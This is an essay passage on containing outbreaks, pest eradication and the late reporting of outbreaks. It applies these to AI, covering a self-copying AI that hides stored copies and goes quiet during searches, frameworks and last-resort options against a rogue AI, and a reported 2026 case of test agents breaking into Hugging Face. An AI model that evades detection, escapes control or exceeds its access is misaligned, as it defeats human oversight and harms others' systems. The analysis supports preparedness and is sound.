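Some places, including China, contained the virus where Britain failed. According to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, China had reported 96,972 cases and 4,791 deaths by the end of 2020, or 3.2 deaths per million people. England had recorded about 1,170 per million by early December. Outsiders have reason to doubt China's count, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 300 to 1. China's health officials aimed to stop transmission completely, using strict stay-at-home orders, repeated testing of entire cities and contact tracing by satellite positioning.

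Taiwan recorded seven deaths in 2020 among about 24 million people. New Zealand recorded 25, and its March lockdown ended local transmission by June. South Korea had one of the largest outbreaks outside China in late February. It did not eliminate the virus that year, but with mass testing and aggressive tracing it kept deaths to about 900 among about 52 million people, without a national lockdown.

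These countries got the same result under very different conditions. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea is effectively one because its only land border is closed. Taiwan had rebuilt its epidemic services after SARS, and South Korea had changed its laws on testing and tracing after its 2015 MERS outbreak. China had a large outbreak and a late start.

China's case shows that a country can reopen its containment window by accepting measures it would earlier have thought impossible. Closing cities of millions is a kind of response capacity, though an extremely expensive one. Suppression lasts only as long as the borders keep the virus out, so each of these countries had to keep guarding against introductions from abroad until vaccines arrived. In the terms of the invasion curve, they had eradicated or contained the virus locally but not globally.

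### Whether the world could have stopped it

Global containment required ending every outbreak, including those nobody had noticed. By 1 March, the virus had reached 58 countries besides China. If each had independently had a 95% chance of ending its own outbreak, the chance that all 58 would succeed would have been about 5%. Judging by what happened in Europe and the United States, 95% is far too high.

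The prospects were better in January, when the virus was mostly in one province. Suppose 100 infected people, an invented number, had carried it abroad by the time Wuhan locked down, and each had a 30% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, as Pekar and colleagues found in their simulations. The chance that none of them started one would be practically zero. If China had acted three weeks earlier and exports had fallen by 95%, to 5 people, that chance would be 17%. Alert health departments abroad could have raised it further by finding some of the five.

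Acting three weeks before 23 January would have meant closing Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, on 2 January. China had reported the cluster only two days earlier, and the genome would not be published for more than a week. The government would have had to act on a few dozen cases of pneumonia, without a test or firm evidence that the disease passed between people. Even then, the Southampton model estimates about 5,700 cases in China by the end of February. That is about 70% of the worldwide total for SARS, and SARS-CoV-2 was much harder to detect than the SARS virus.

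Global containment was therefore already unlikely when the virus was recognized, and close to impossible after early February. Pekar and colleagues concluded that the virus was too rare to find for weeks or months, and that it was firmly established in Wuhan by the time doctors identified it. The best chance to contain it was to notice the cluster in mid-December, when perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred people had the virus. Delay between January and March mainly reduced governments' ability to limit the damage at home, where earlier action would still have saved many thousands of lives in England alone.

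### What the pandemic predicts about institutions and AI

Victoria Krakovna drew a lesson for AI during these events, in the spring of 2020. Her *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* is about a gradual rise of AI, or slow takeoff. She uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People usually consider a slow takeoff safer than a fast one because it gives institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

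Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered all of these advantages and that most institutions wasted them. They had experience from SARS but did not apply its lessons to a virus with somewhat different properties. Western governments had at least a month of warning and mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Agreement about the threat came late. People were still calling the virus "overblown" in March, and anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. She expects the same with AI, and doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

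Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI may allow more time to respond than COVID-19 did. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for COVID-19 but would be easily fast enough if decisions about AI stretched over several years. He granted that a slow rise of AI might lack the moment of crisis that finally made governments act.

His argument is sound for the gradual rise that he and Krakovna were discussing, but it isn't reassuring about a runaway AI system. A self-copying program that doubled every three days would turn one copy into about a million in two months, after about twenty doublings. The pandemic is a better guide to that kind of emergency than to a decade of policy, and there the two months are evidence that institutions would act too slowly.

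Shah also pointed out that prevention is possible with AI, because developers can learn from failures in weak systems and keep dangerous ones from ever running, whereas nobody can stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna answered that people can make pandemics rarer by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed but said nobody could hope to eliminate them. The difference is real, since an AI system exists only because someone decided to build it. But prevention depends on institutions acting before an emergency, and their record on that is also poor. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet most governments had not bought enough masks.

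In a third objection, Shah suggested that COVID-19 had brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the causes of misbehaviour in AI would stay much the same as systems grew stronger. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, answered that governments had failed at straightforward problems that experts already understood. Shah agreed and added a note to his comment saying that novelty did not explain the failure. He still held that institutions would do better with AI, partly because he expected that people could agree not to build powerful systems if making them safe proved impossible.

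Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, thought that the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. He argued that the virus appeared that winter and changed everything within weeks, whereas gradually improving AI would visibly be doing a large share of the world's work well before it became dangerous. Ben Pace, another of the people behind LessWrong, replied that the world had seen swine flu, bird flu and Ebola in the previous two decades and had still prepared badly. Krakovna then refined her comparison, writing that the response during 2020 resembles a takeoff lasting months and the state of readiness before 2020 resembles a slow takeoff.

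That refinement answers most of Barnett's objection. His point about visibility still partly holds, because a technology that people use every day is hard to overlook. But people can notice a technology without agreeing that a stronger version would be dangerous. Krakovna imagines household robot owners who conclude from their own harmless robots that the fears are exaggerated.

The later course of the pandemic gives Krakovna mixed support on whether institutions learn. In a comment after the Omicron variant appeared, she noted that Britain had delayed restrictions against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found that all four governments failed to act on Alpha until infections were critical, although the threat was entirely foreseeable. Yet when Delta emerged in 2021, they delayed their planned reopening to give the vaccination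 programme more time. Krakovna also thought that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope. Institutions seem to get better at handling a threat when they have recently faced one in nearly the same form. That would help with a series of similar AI accidents, but much less with the first accident of a new kind.

A later forum post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, argues that COVID-19 soon became impossible to eradicate, and predicts that people will likewise have to live with human-level AI once they build it, even if it kills millions. AI would also be harder to give up than a virus because it is useful. But the post treats only the typical response as worth planning for, and that would have been a poor forecast for Taiwan or New Zealand.

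Arnold expected AI companies to vary in the same way. He thought several would have similar technology shortly before AI becomes transformative, and that some would be as careful as New Zealand or Singapore while others would lack the political will to slow down. New Zealand's caution protected New Zealanders because the country could close its borders to a virus that others had failed to stop. A careful AI company could not shut out a system that a careless competitor released, so its restraint would not protect its own staff or customers.

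## When eradication is abandoned

In March 2020 British officials kept trying to contain the coronavirus after containment had failed. Pest agencies more often have to decide whether to keep trying, and they usually do so formally, with a date, a budget and a stated reason.

### Conditions for eradication

In 1995 the Australian researchers Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien listed six conditions for eradicating a pest. Three of them are essential:

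- Managers remove individuals faster than the population replaces them, however few are left.
- No new individuals come in from outside.
- The method can reach every individual that could breed.

The remaining conditions help decide whether eradication is better than permanent control. Managers should be able to detect the pest when it is rare, the benefits should exceed the costs, and the public should accept the measures.

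Suppose a pest triples its numbers each year and managers then kill 80% of it. The population shrinks by 40% a year, so it takes about 18 years to get from 10,000 animals to the last one. With a 90% kill rate it takes about 8 years. But if the kill rate drops to 60% once the survivors are scattered and hard to find, the population grows by 20% a year.

Some lists also include traits of the pest itself. According to *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy*, a good target for eradication breeds and disperses slowly and lives on few kinds of host. The trait of having few hosts is doubtful, because Howse, Haywood and Lester (2023), in *Sociality reduces the probability of eradication success of arthropod pests*, found that campaigns against insects with many hosts succeeded more often, possibly because insects with broad diets take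 poisoned bait more readily.

### How often campaigns succeed

Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn produced the best-known figures on infestation size by analysing 53 infestations of 18 weeds that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted a weed as eradicated after three years in a row without a plant.

| Infested area when mapped (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Share eradicated | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, under way |
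|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% | none | 42,751 |

At an estimated $96 per work hour, a success in the smallest class cost about $6,000, while each unfinished project in the largest class had already cost about $4.1 million. The three successes above 100 hectares are less encouraging than they look, because the weeds in each covered less than one hectare, scattered over a wide area. Staff had to search all of the land but treat very little of it.

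The unfinished projects were not failures, and some may have succeeded later. How researchers count such cases greatly affects the success rate. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, studied 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, and about 51% had succeeded. They counted every campaign still running in December 2009 as a failure. Howse and colleagues included only finished campaigns, and 169 of the 227 attempts they studied against insects and other arthropods (74%) had succeeded. The two studies also cover different organisms, so the counting rule probably explains only part of the gap.

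Howse and colleagues found that the odds of successful eradication were nearly three times higher on islands than on continents, which fits the condition about re-entry. The odds were 79% lower for social insects, such as ants and wasps, than for other species in a model that adjusted for location, date, duration and hosts. The raw failure rates were much closer, at 33% for social insects and 24% for other species. A colony can lose most of its workers and still produce young, so killing individuals achieves less than it seems to. The model leaves out infested area and cost because at least 117 campaigns had no record of them.

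Other studies find that area matters most. In an earlier analysis of 136 campaigns by Pluess's team, it was the only factor that clearly mattered. The team's later study also found that campaigns did better if they began within four years of someone noticing the problem. Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2014) compiled 672 programmes against arthropods and found that success depended on the infested area and on how easily managers could detect the species. A programme's cost depended mostly on the size of the infestation and did not determine the outcome. A large budget is therefore weak evidence that a campaign will work, and may only mean that it started late.

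### Five decisions

| Pest | Found | Decision | Who decided | Effort by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varroa mite, Australia | June 2022 | End eradication, September 2023 | A national group of governments and farming industries | A response budgeted at A$132 million, and the loss of more than 30,000 hives |
| Polyphagous shot-hole borer, Perth | August 2021 | End eradication, June 2025 | A national group of the same kind | A national plan of about A$41 million |
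| Emerald ash borer, United States | 2002 | End the federal quarantine, January 2021 | The US Department of Agriculture | 18 years of federal regulation |
| Red imported fire ant, Queensland | 2001 | Continue | Australia's federal and state governments | More than 20 years, with A$593 million committed for 2023–27 |
| Northern giant hornet, Washington State | 2019 | Declare eradication, December 2024 | State and federal agriculture departments | Removal of four nests, then three years of trapping without a find |

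Varroa is a mite that feeds on honeybees and spreads viruses among them. Inspectors found it in hives that the government kept at the port of Newcastle, New South Wales, to detect such arrivals. The authorities killed the managed bees around each detection and poisoned wild colonies nearby. In September 2023, after several new detections outside the known zones, the national group overseeing the response concluded that eradication was no longer technically feasible. Officials also cited beekeepers who had not tested their hives or had moved them without permission. Eradicating varroa requires every beekeeper's cooperation, including from those whose bees will be killed.

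Eradicating the shot-hole borer proved infeasible for a different reason. This tiny beetle grows a fungus inside living trees, where no insecticide reliably reached the beetle. Crews could only prune or fell infested trees, many of them in gardens and parks, while the beetle spread through the suburbs.

Efforts to eradicate the emerald ash borer ended long before the formal decision to abandon them. Midwestern agencies at first felled the ash trees around known infestations, but gave this up within a few years. Tree rings later showed that the beetle had reached Michigan by the mid-1990s, some years before anybody identified it. A quarantine on moving ash wood stayed in place to contain the beetle, but the beetle kept spreading. It was in 35 states by the time the US Department of Agriculture dropped the quarantine and moved the money to other measures, including the release of wasps that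 attack the beetle.

The hornet was an easier target. There were only a few nests, all in one corner of the state, and staff could tie a radio tag to a captured hornet and follow it to its nest. Removing a nest removed the queen and her offspring together, so in this case being a social insect made the species easier to eradicate.

Queensland's fire ants are harder to classify. Poisoned bait works on them, and Australia has eradicated separate arrivals at ports in Brisbane, Gladstone and Sydney. But the main infestation lies inside a zone of more than 800,000 hectares, and a 2021 review for the governments funding the programme concluded that its existing budget and methods would not eradicate it. The governments responded by raising the budget. Howse and colleagues compiled fire ant campaigns and found that four of the seven on continents had failed, compared with one of the five on islands.

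### Stopping too late and too early

Money already spent should not affect the decision to continue a campaign, because it is gone either way. Suppose finishing would cost another $600 million and success would be worth $5 billion. Whether the campaign has already cost $10 million or $1 billion, it should continue if the chance of success is 20%, because the expected benefit is $1 billion. If the chance is 10%, the expected benefit is $500 million, and the campaign should stop unless it also slows the pest enough to make up the $100 million difference.

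People find it hard to write off an investment, and the staff who know the most about a campaign often have jobs that depend on it. Managers do seem to stop late. In Howse and colleagues' data, failed attempts lasted a median of four years and successful ones two, and each extra year was associated with about 11% lower odds of success. Difficult pests take longer, so this does not show that persistence causes failure, but a manager whose campaign has run for twice the usual time has reason to doubt that it will succeed. Among failed campaigns with a recorded cause, 56% were attributed to treatment that did not work well enough, which managers can often see early from pest counts.

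Stopping too early is a harder mistake to notice, because the pest then spreads and becomes permanent, which looks like proof that eradication was impossible. Nobody sees what would have happened if the campaign had continued. A decline in political or public support was cited in a third of the failed campaigns, so in some of them people may have caused the failure by expecting it. A beekeeper who thinks the programme will end next month has little reason to report a mite and lose the hives. Abandoned campaigns are then counted as failures, which lowers the success rate that the next government finds in the statistics.

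Continuing too long is also easier to correct than stopping too early. A government that continues for a year too long can stop the next year, but one that stops a year too early may face an infestation several times larger if it changes its mind. This is a reason to lean toward continuing, but a weaker one than it seems, because continuing does harm beyond the money spent. Australian beekeepers lost healthy hives to the campaign, which also delayed their learning to live with the mite. Agreeing before a campaign starts on the conditions for stopping it would help prevent both mistakes.

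### How to prove that a pest has gone

It is also hard to know when to stop a campaign that seems to be succeeding, because a few survivors may remain undetected. Many agencies rely on rules of thumb that don't account for search effort. According to Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, a common one is two years without a detection for animals and three to five years for weeds.

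Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a better answer. Let p be the chance, before the surveys, that the pest is still there, and d the chance that one survey finds it if it is. If n surveys in a row find nothing, there are two possible explanations. Either the pest is there and every survey missed it, which has probability p(1 − d)^n, or it has gone, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that it remains is the first as a share of both:

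p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

If the pest has a 90% chance of remaining before the surveys (p = 0.9), ten blank surveys reduce that chance to about 1% when each survey has a 50% chance of finding it, but only to about 84% when each has a 5% chance. Getting below 5% would take 8 blank surveys in the first case and 101 in the second.

The starting value p matters as well. Ramsey and colleagues imagine two islands where managers have poisoned the rats, covering all of one island but leaving large gaps on the other. If equal searches then find no rats on either, the fully covered island is more likely to be free of them. When managers are already 90% sure of success, finding nothing makes them 95% sure if their searches had a combined 53% chance of detecting any survivors. To make them 99% sure, the searches need a 91% chance of detecting them. Estimates of p come from experts, past campaigns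 against similar species, or simulations of the killing.

Researchers can estimate d from the campaign itself. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* covers two sites surveyed for 59 months and estimates that a sticky trap has a 0.279 probability of detecting a given ant. If each survey had that chance of finding the last survivors, 21 surveys that found nothing would lower the probability that ants remain from 90% to 1%. For another Argentine ant campaign, *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication* combines several kinds of search and estimates a 95.7% probability that the ants are gone. *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore* (Henderson, Charlton and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to help officials decide when to stop paying for searches.

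The confidence needed to declare eradication depends on the cost of being wrong. Ramsey and colleagues describe a rule that adds the cost of the searches to the expected cost of a false declaration and stops searching where the total is lowest. If p is again 0.9, d is 0.5, a survey costs $100,000 and a false declaration costs $50 million, the total is lowest after 12 blank surveys. Raising the cost of a false declaration to $500 million increases that number only to 15, because each survey halves the remaining risk. The quality of the search matters far more. With d at 0.05 and a false declaration costing $50 million, the total is lowest after a little over 100 blank surveys.

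The formula's weak point is that it treats the surveys as independent. If some survivors never enter a trap, more nights with the same traps will not find them. Ramsey and colleagues therefore recommend mixing methods, including some, such as cameras, that do not need the animal to do anything.

### A copy that hides

Nobody has measured p or d for an AI system that has copied itself onto other people's machines. There is no earlier campaign from which to estimate p, and d would depend on what the copies were doing. A running copy uses electricity and computing time and may send messages, all of which an alert owner could notice. A stored copy is just a file and produces none of these signs.

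Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding running copies and no chance of finding stored ones, and that if any copies survive, there is a one in five chance that all of them are stored. Starting from p = 0.9, ten blank searches leave a 64% chance that the system survives, compared with 1% if every copy were running. No number of further searches of the same kind would bring the 64% down. Combining search methods helps with animals because a rat that avoids traps still has to move around, so a camera can record it, but a file on a disconnected disk produces no activity to detect.

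A search that found nothing would also be weaker evidence that the system was gone if the system was trying to avoid detection. Fire ants don't know that anyone is counting them, but a system that could tell when people were searching might stop its activity until they had finished, so d would be lowest during the search.

Stored copies also violate the condition that re-entry can be prevented. Managers can inspect cargo and close a border to cattle, but a stored copy is already inside the border and can start running again. Even malware with no intelligence can persist for years on machines that nobody cleans. If the system is based on published weights, which nobody can recall, the best achievable outcome is that no copy is running out of control.

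Some of this may be too pessimistic, because a stored copy of a model does no harm until something starts it. Running it takes a machine, electricity and often a network connection, each of which gives searchers another chance to find it, and a large model needs hardware that is hard to hide. Weeds with long-lived seed banks are a similar case. Staff cannot remove the seeds, but they can return each year and kill new plants before they seed. California eradicated weeds this way on small sites that it could afford to keep visiting.

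### "Extremely costly" or "impossible"

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response framework on whether people can recover control. It adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, under which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". An extremely costly incident calls for a response plan, but when recovery is impossible no response can work, so the only useful work is to make recovery possible beforehand. Gruetzemacher's examples are robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly authorises them, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand.

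Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidental incidents, in which systems interact too fast or too closely for people to follow, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against its controllers. For accidents it recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when the stock market plunges. For adversarial incidents it recommends escalating in steps, each requiring higher authority, and not relaxing until someone has verified that the threat is gone. One of its adversarial scenarios, in which a capable system has just escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify, describes a containment window under a different name.

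The measures fall into three classes:

- Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or cutting networks.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity, and would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water.

According to Gruetzemacher, a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This rule seems too slow for a threat that spreads. If damage doubles every three days, then three days after it equals the damage a Class 1 response would do, it will be twice as large. The damage from a response should be compared with the damage still to come, as it is for an insect that has so far killed only a few trees. That comparison depends on a forecast, and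 the framework does not cover detection or verification.

Containment alone does not eliminate the system in this framework either. Gruetzemacher expects that relaxing the measures without removing the system would bring the original problem back, and describes a system that stores itself in pieces on household devices and restarts when it detects that the restrictions have ended. People could keep the restrictions forever, or they could replace the affected hardware and be almost certain the system was gone. Gruetzemacher thinks they are unlikely to pay for replacement unless the damage is already close to existential. The screwworm barrier in Panama disrupted daily life far less than a network shutdown would, and it still failed after about 17 years.

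People would also have to judge during the incident which of the two categories it belonged to. That judgement has the same flaw as a decision to abandon eradication, because if officials decide an incident can't be contained and do nothing, containment becomes impossible. Gruetzemacher proposes sorting incidents beforehand, which at least allows time for argument. Doing the same would have helped with several of the pests.

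### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. It finds that each of the three options it considers would do serious damage, be unreliable, or both.

The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse across the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and one across a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and data centres may be among the better protected. The power grid would probably suffer more than the computers. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first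 strike and retaliate. The attack would make sense only if it damaged the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight back, and Vermeer doubts that these conditions could all hold at once.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating, but it would not remove any of them. It would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military functions and the control systems of critical infrastructure, and people would have to organise the eradication without the internet. A shutdown may not even be possible, because the network has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, and most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States. Disabling the domain name system, which turns website names into addresses, might be easier because nine of its twelve main operators are based in the United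 States. However, stored records would keep the system partly working for about a day, and a capable AI could do without it.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. One version would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, and the other would find the system and delete it. Vermeer compares the first to releasing an invasive pest. Both would probably do less damage than the other options, but nobody has built either, and a tightly controlled program of the second kind might lose to an opponent with no such limits. The American response to the emerald ash borer also ended with the release of a natural enemy, but the wasps were meant to reduce the beetle's numbers, not eradicate it. Gruetzemacher would use such tools after containment rather than to achieve it, because they act too slowly to cut a system off from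 what it depends on.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that prevention therefore matters most. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably work better and do less harm where responders can identify specific targets. These measures depend on agreements between governments and companies that nobody could negotiate during a crisis, so Vermeer recommends making those agreements beforehand.

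## Why early outbreaks are hidden or reported late

An agreement on how to respond is useful only if someone raises the alarm while a response can still work. Alarms come late for three reasons. People may miss the threat because they lack a test or are not looking. They may see it without understanding it, as in Birmingham in 1966, when doctors recognised smallpox only after about 45 cases. Or they may understand it and choose not to tell anyone who could act.

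These causes all look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. Better tests help people who can't see a threat, and expert advice helps people who can't interpret what they see. Neither does much when people know about a threat and keep quiet, which requires changing what they stand to gain or lose by reporting it.

### What a government gains by reporting

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government's decision whether to report an outbreak as a signalling game. The government has private but imperfect evidence of the outbreak, and other countries have to infer what it knows from what it does. If it reports, they may send vaccines and experts, but they may also stop buying its goods. If it keeps quiet, it may keep its trade, but the epidemic will probably grow larger.

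In a simplified model, a government that reports an outbreak receives help worth H but faces sanctions that cost it S. If it stays silent, it receives no help, and there is a probability q that outsiders discover the outbreak and impose the same sanctions, so its average cost is q × S. The government does better by reporting if H > S × (1 − q).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outbreak would do $500 million of damage without foreign help and $200 million with it, so that H is $300 million. Sanctions would cost $400 million. If nobody would ever discover a hidden outbreak, reporting costs $600 million in total and silence costs $500 million, so the government keeps quiet. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence costs $620 million on average, so the government reports. If other countries then double the sanctions to $800 million, reporting costs $1,000 million and silence costs $740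 million on average, so the government keeps quiet again.

Harsh sanctions also give governments less reason to look for cases. Suppose a search costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of finding an outbreak that outsiders would never discover. Finding it is useful only because the government can then ask for help, which saves it $300 million before sanctions. If sanctions cost $100 million, a discovery saves $200 million, so the search is worth $20 million and the government pays for it. If sanctions cost $250 million, a discovery saves only $50 million and the search is worth $5 million, so the government doesn't search, though it would still report an outbreak it found by chance. If sanctions cost more than $300 million, it neither searches nor reports. Penalties for reporting can therefore be the reason a government fails to detect an outbreak.

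In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, trade restrictions also encourage reporting when countries impose them because they fear an undetected outbreak, since a country that stays silent then loses trade too. In the example with no chance of discovery, a suspicion that cost the country $150 million would raise the cost of not reporting to $650 million, and the government would report. Malani and Laxminarayan also find that better tests may not produce more reports, because a country that reports truthfully then loses more trade. Unofficial sources such as news reports are less likely to discourage disclosure, because the government does not control them.

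There is some evidence that real governments behave this way. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after 1988, when vaccination requirements for the Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca began, especially in countries that had previously reported relatively few cases. After a scheme for supplying vaccine began in 1996, reporting rose in countries that had never reported an outbreak. But Africa also had its largest recorded meningitis epidemic that year, so some of the increase was probably due to more disease rather than greater willingness to report. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, also finds evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delays.

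### Sick herds and shared costs

Farmers face a similar choice over a sick herd. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection*, point out that farmers know how much effort they put into keeping disease out and whether their herd is now infected, but the government does not. Compensation for slaughtered animals makes farmers more willing to report an infection, but it also weakens their reason to prevent one by reducing their losses.

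Suppose a farmer has a herd worth $100,000. A farmer who hides an infection can expect to sell the animals for $60,000 before anyone notices, and so will report it only if compensation exceeds $60,000. Precautions cost $5,000 a year and cut the chance of infection from 20% to 10%. They pay for themselves only if an infection costs the farmer more than $50,000, which means compensation must be less than $50,000. No single payment can therefore encourage both reporting and precautions.

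A government can get farmers both to take precautions and to report infections by making the payment depend on the precautions. If it pays $80,000 to farmers who took them and $61,000 to farmers who didn't, every farmer with an infected herd reports it. Precautions now cost $5,000 plus a 10% chance of losing $20,000, or $7,000 on average. Going without them means a 20% chance of losing $39,000, or $7,800 on average. Since 2016, the US Department of Agriculture has similarly required larger poultry farms to have a biosecurity plan before it pays for flocks lost to bird flu. Checking that a farm follows its plan is difficult.

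Australia's governments and farming industries agree in advance how to split the cost of responding to pests and diseases. They signed a cost-sharing agreement for animal diseases in 2002 and another for plant pests, the Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed, in 2005. Under the plant deed, governments pay the whole cost of eradicating pests that mainly threaten the public. Their share falls to 80%, 50% or 20% as more of the benefit goes to the industry, which raises its part through levies on its members. The parties reimburse owners for property destroyed in the response. A party that suspects a new pest must notify the others within 24 hours.

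A grower who reports therefore does not bear the loss alone, and an industry that pays for part of every campaign has reason to press its members to take precautions. The parties also don't have to negotiate who pays while the pest spreads. However, some beekeepers did not cooperate with the varroa mite campaign despite the deed, and reimbursement lasts only while the parties think eradication can work.

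### Guangdong, 2002–2003

China officially reported SARS to WHO 87 days after the first known case appeared in November 2002. Officials in Guangdong province knew something was wrong for much of that time. In late January 2003 a team of experts reported to the provincial health bureau on an unusual pneumonia. Officials had marked the report top secret, and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but many staff were away for the Lunar New Year. Chinese rules at the time made an outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor who warned the public risked prosecution.

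On 10 February 2003, before China's health ministry had reported the outbreak, WHO's Beijing office received an email claiming that a strange contagious disease had killed more than 100 people in Guangdong within a week. The death toll was wrong, but WHO asked about the outbreak, and the ministry's report arrived the next day. Later that month, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, who carried the disease to Toronto, Singapore and Vietnam.

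Reporting was also late because nobody identified the virus until March, and for a time Chinese scientists blamed a bacterium. By April the disease had a name, but officials in Beijing were still hiding patients. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the city's hospitals held far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the official count for Beijing rose from 37 to 339, and the health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts.

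### The 24-hour rule and Wuhan

Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, largely because of SARS. The old version had required reports only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the new one, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that might be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which WHO's Director-General can formally declare. Officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict trade or travel because of it. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify WHO.

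The reporting deadline starts only when the state assesses the event, so a state can't miss it before looking closely, and WHO can't punish a state that does miss it. The regulations also allow WHO to act on unofficial reports and ask the state to verify them, and the state must reply within 24 hours. This probably changes the state's incentive more than the deadline does, because in the simple model it raises q, the chance that outsiders find out anyway. If q is high enough, even a government that fears sanctions does better by reporting.

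On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia to her superiors. On 30 December Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at another Wuhan hospital, received a laboratory report that listed a SARS coronavirus. She sent it to a colleague, and it reached the eye doctor Li Wenliang, who warned former classmates in a private chat group. Ai's hospital reprimanded her. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had taken action against eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January Li signed a statement in which the police accused him of making false comments.

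WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December, from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and from ProMED, a service that circulates unofficial outbreak reports. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. The unofficial reports reached WHO within a day or so of the first leaks, but they contained only what local officials had chosen to publish.

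Chinese laboratories had sequenced the SARS-CoV-2 genome by about 3 January 2020, when the National Health Commission told them not to publish findings about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence on 5 January. A colleague in Australia published the team's sequence on 11 January, and China shared official sequences the next day. The authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification". The delay in publishing the genome held up the tests that other countries needed to detect the virus.

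The official case count stood at 41 for several days in mid-January, during the annual session of Hubei's provincial assembly. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist who became famous during SARS, confirmed on state television that the virus passed between people. Laxminarayan and Malani had written in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009) that plans for containing a severe influenza pandemic depend on recognising human transmission within about three weeks of the first case. The first known patients in Wuhan had fallen ill in early December, so recognition took at least six weeks.

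All three causes contributed. Doctors missed most infections while the virus spread, and transmission between people is hard to prove from a few dozen patients, many of whom had visited the same market. Some doctors in Wuhan did understand enough by 30 December to warn others, but their superiors and the police stopped them. This fits poorly with a model that treats a government as a single decision-maker, because the doctors were willing to share what they knew, and those who silenced them probably feared for their own careers more than for China's exports. Help for the country gives a city official who expects blame for the outbreak little reason to report it.

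### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model, with reduced safeguards, and were taking a difficult cybersecurity test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and the contact of 17 July comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

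| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
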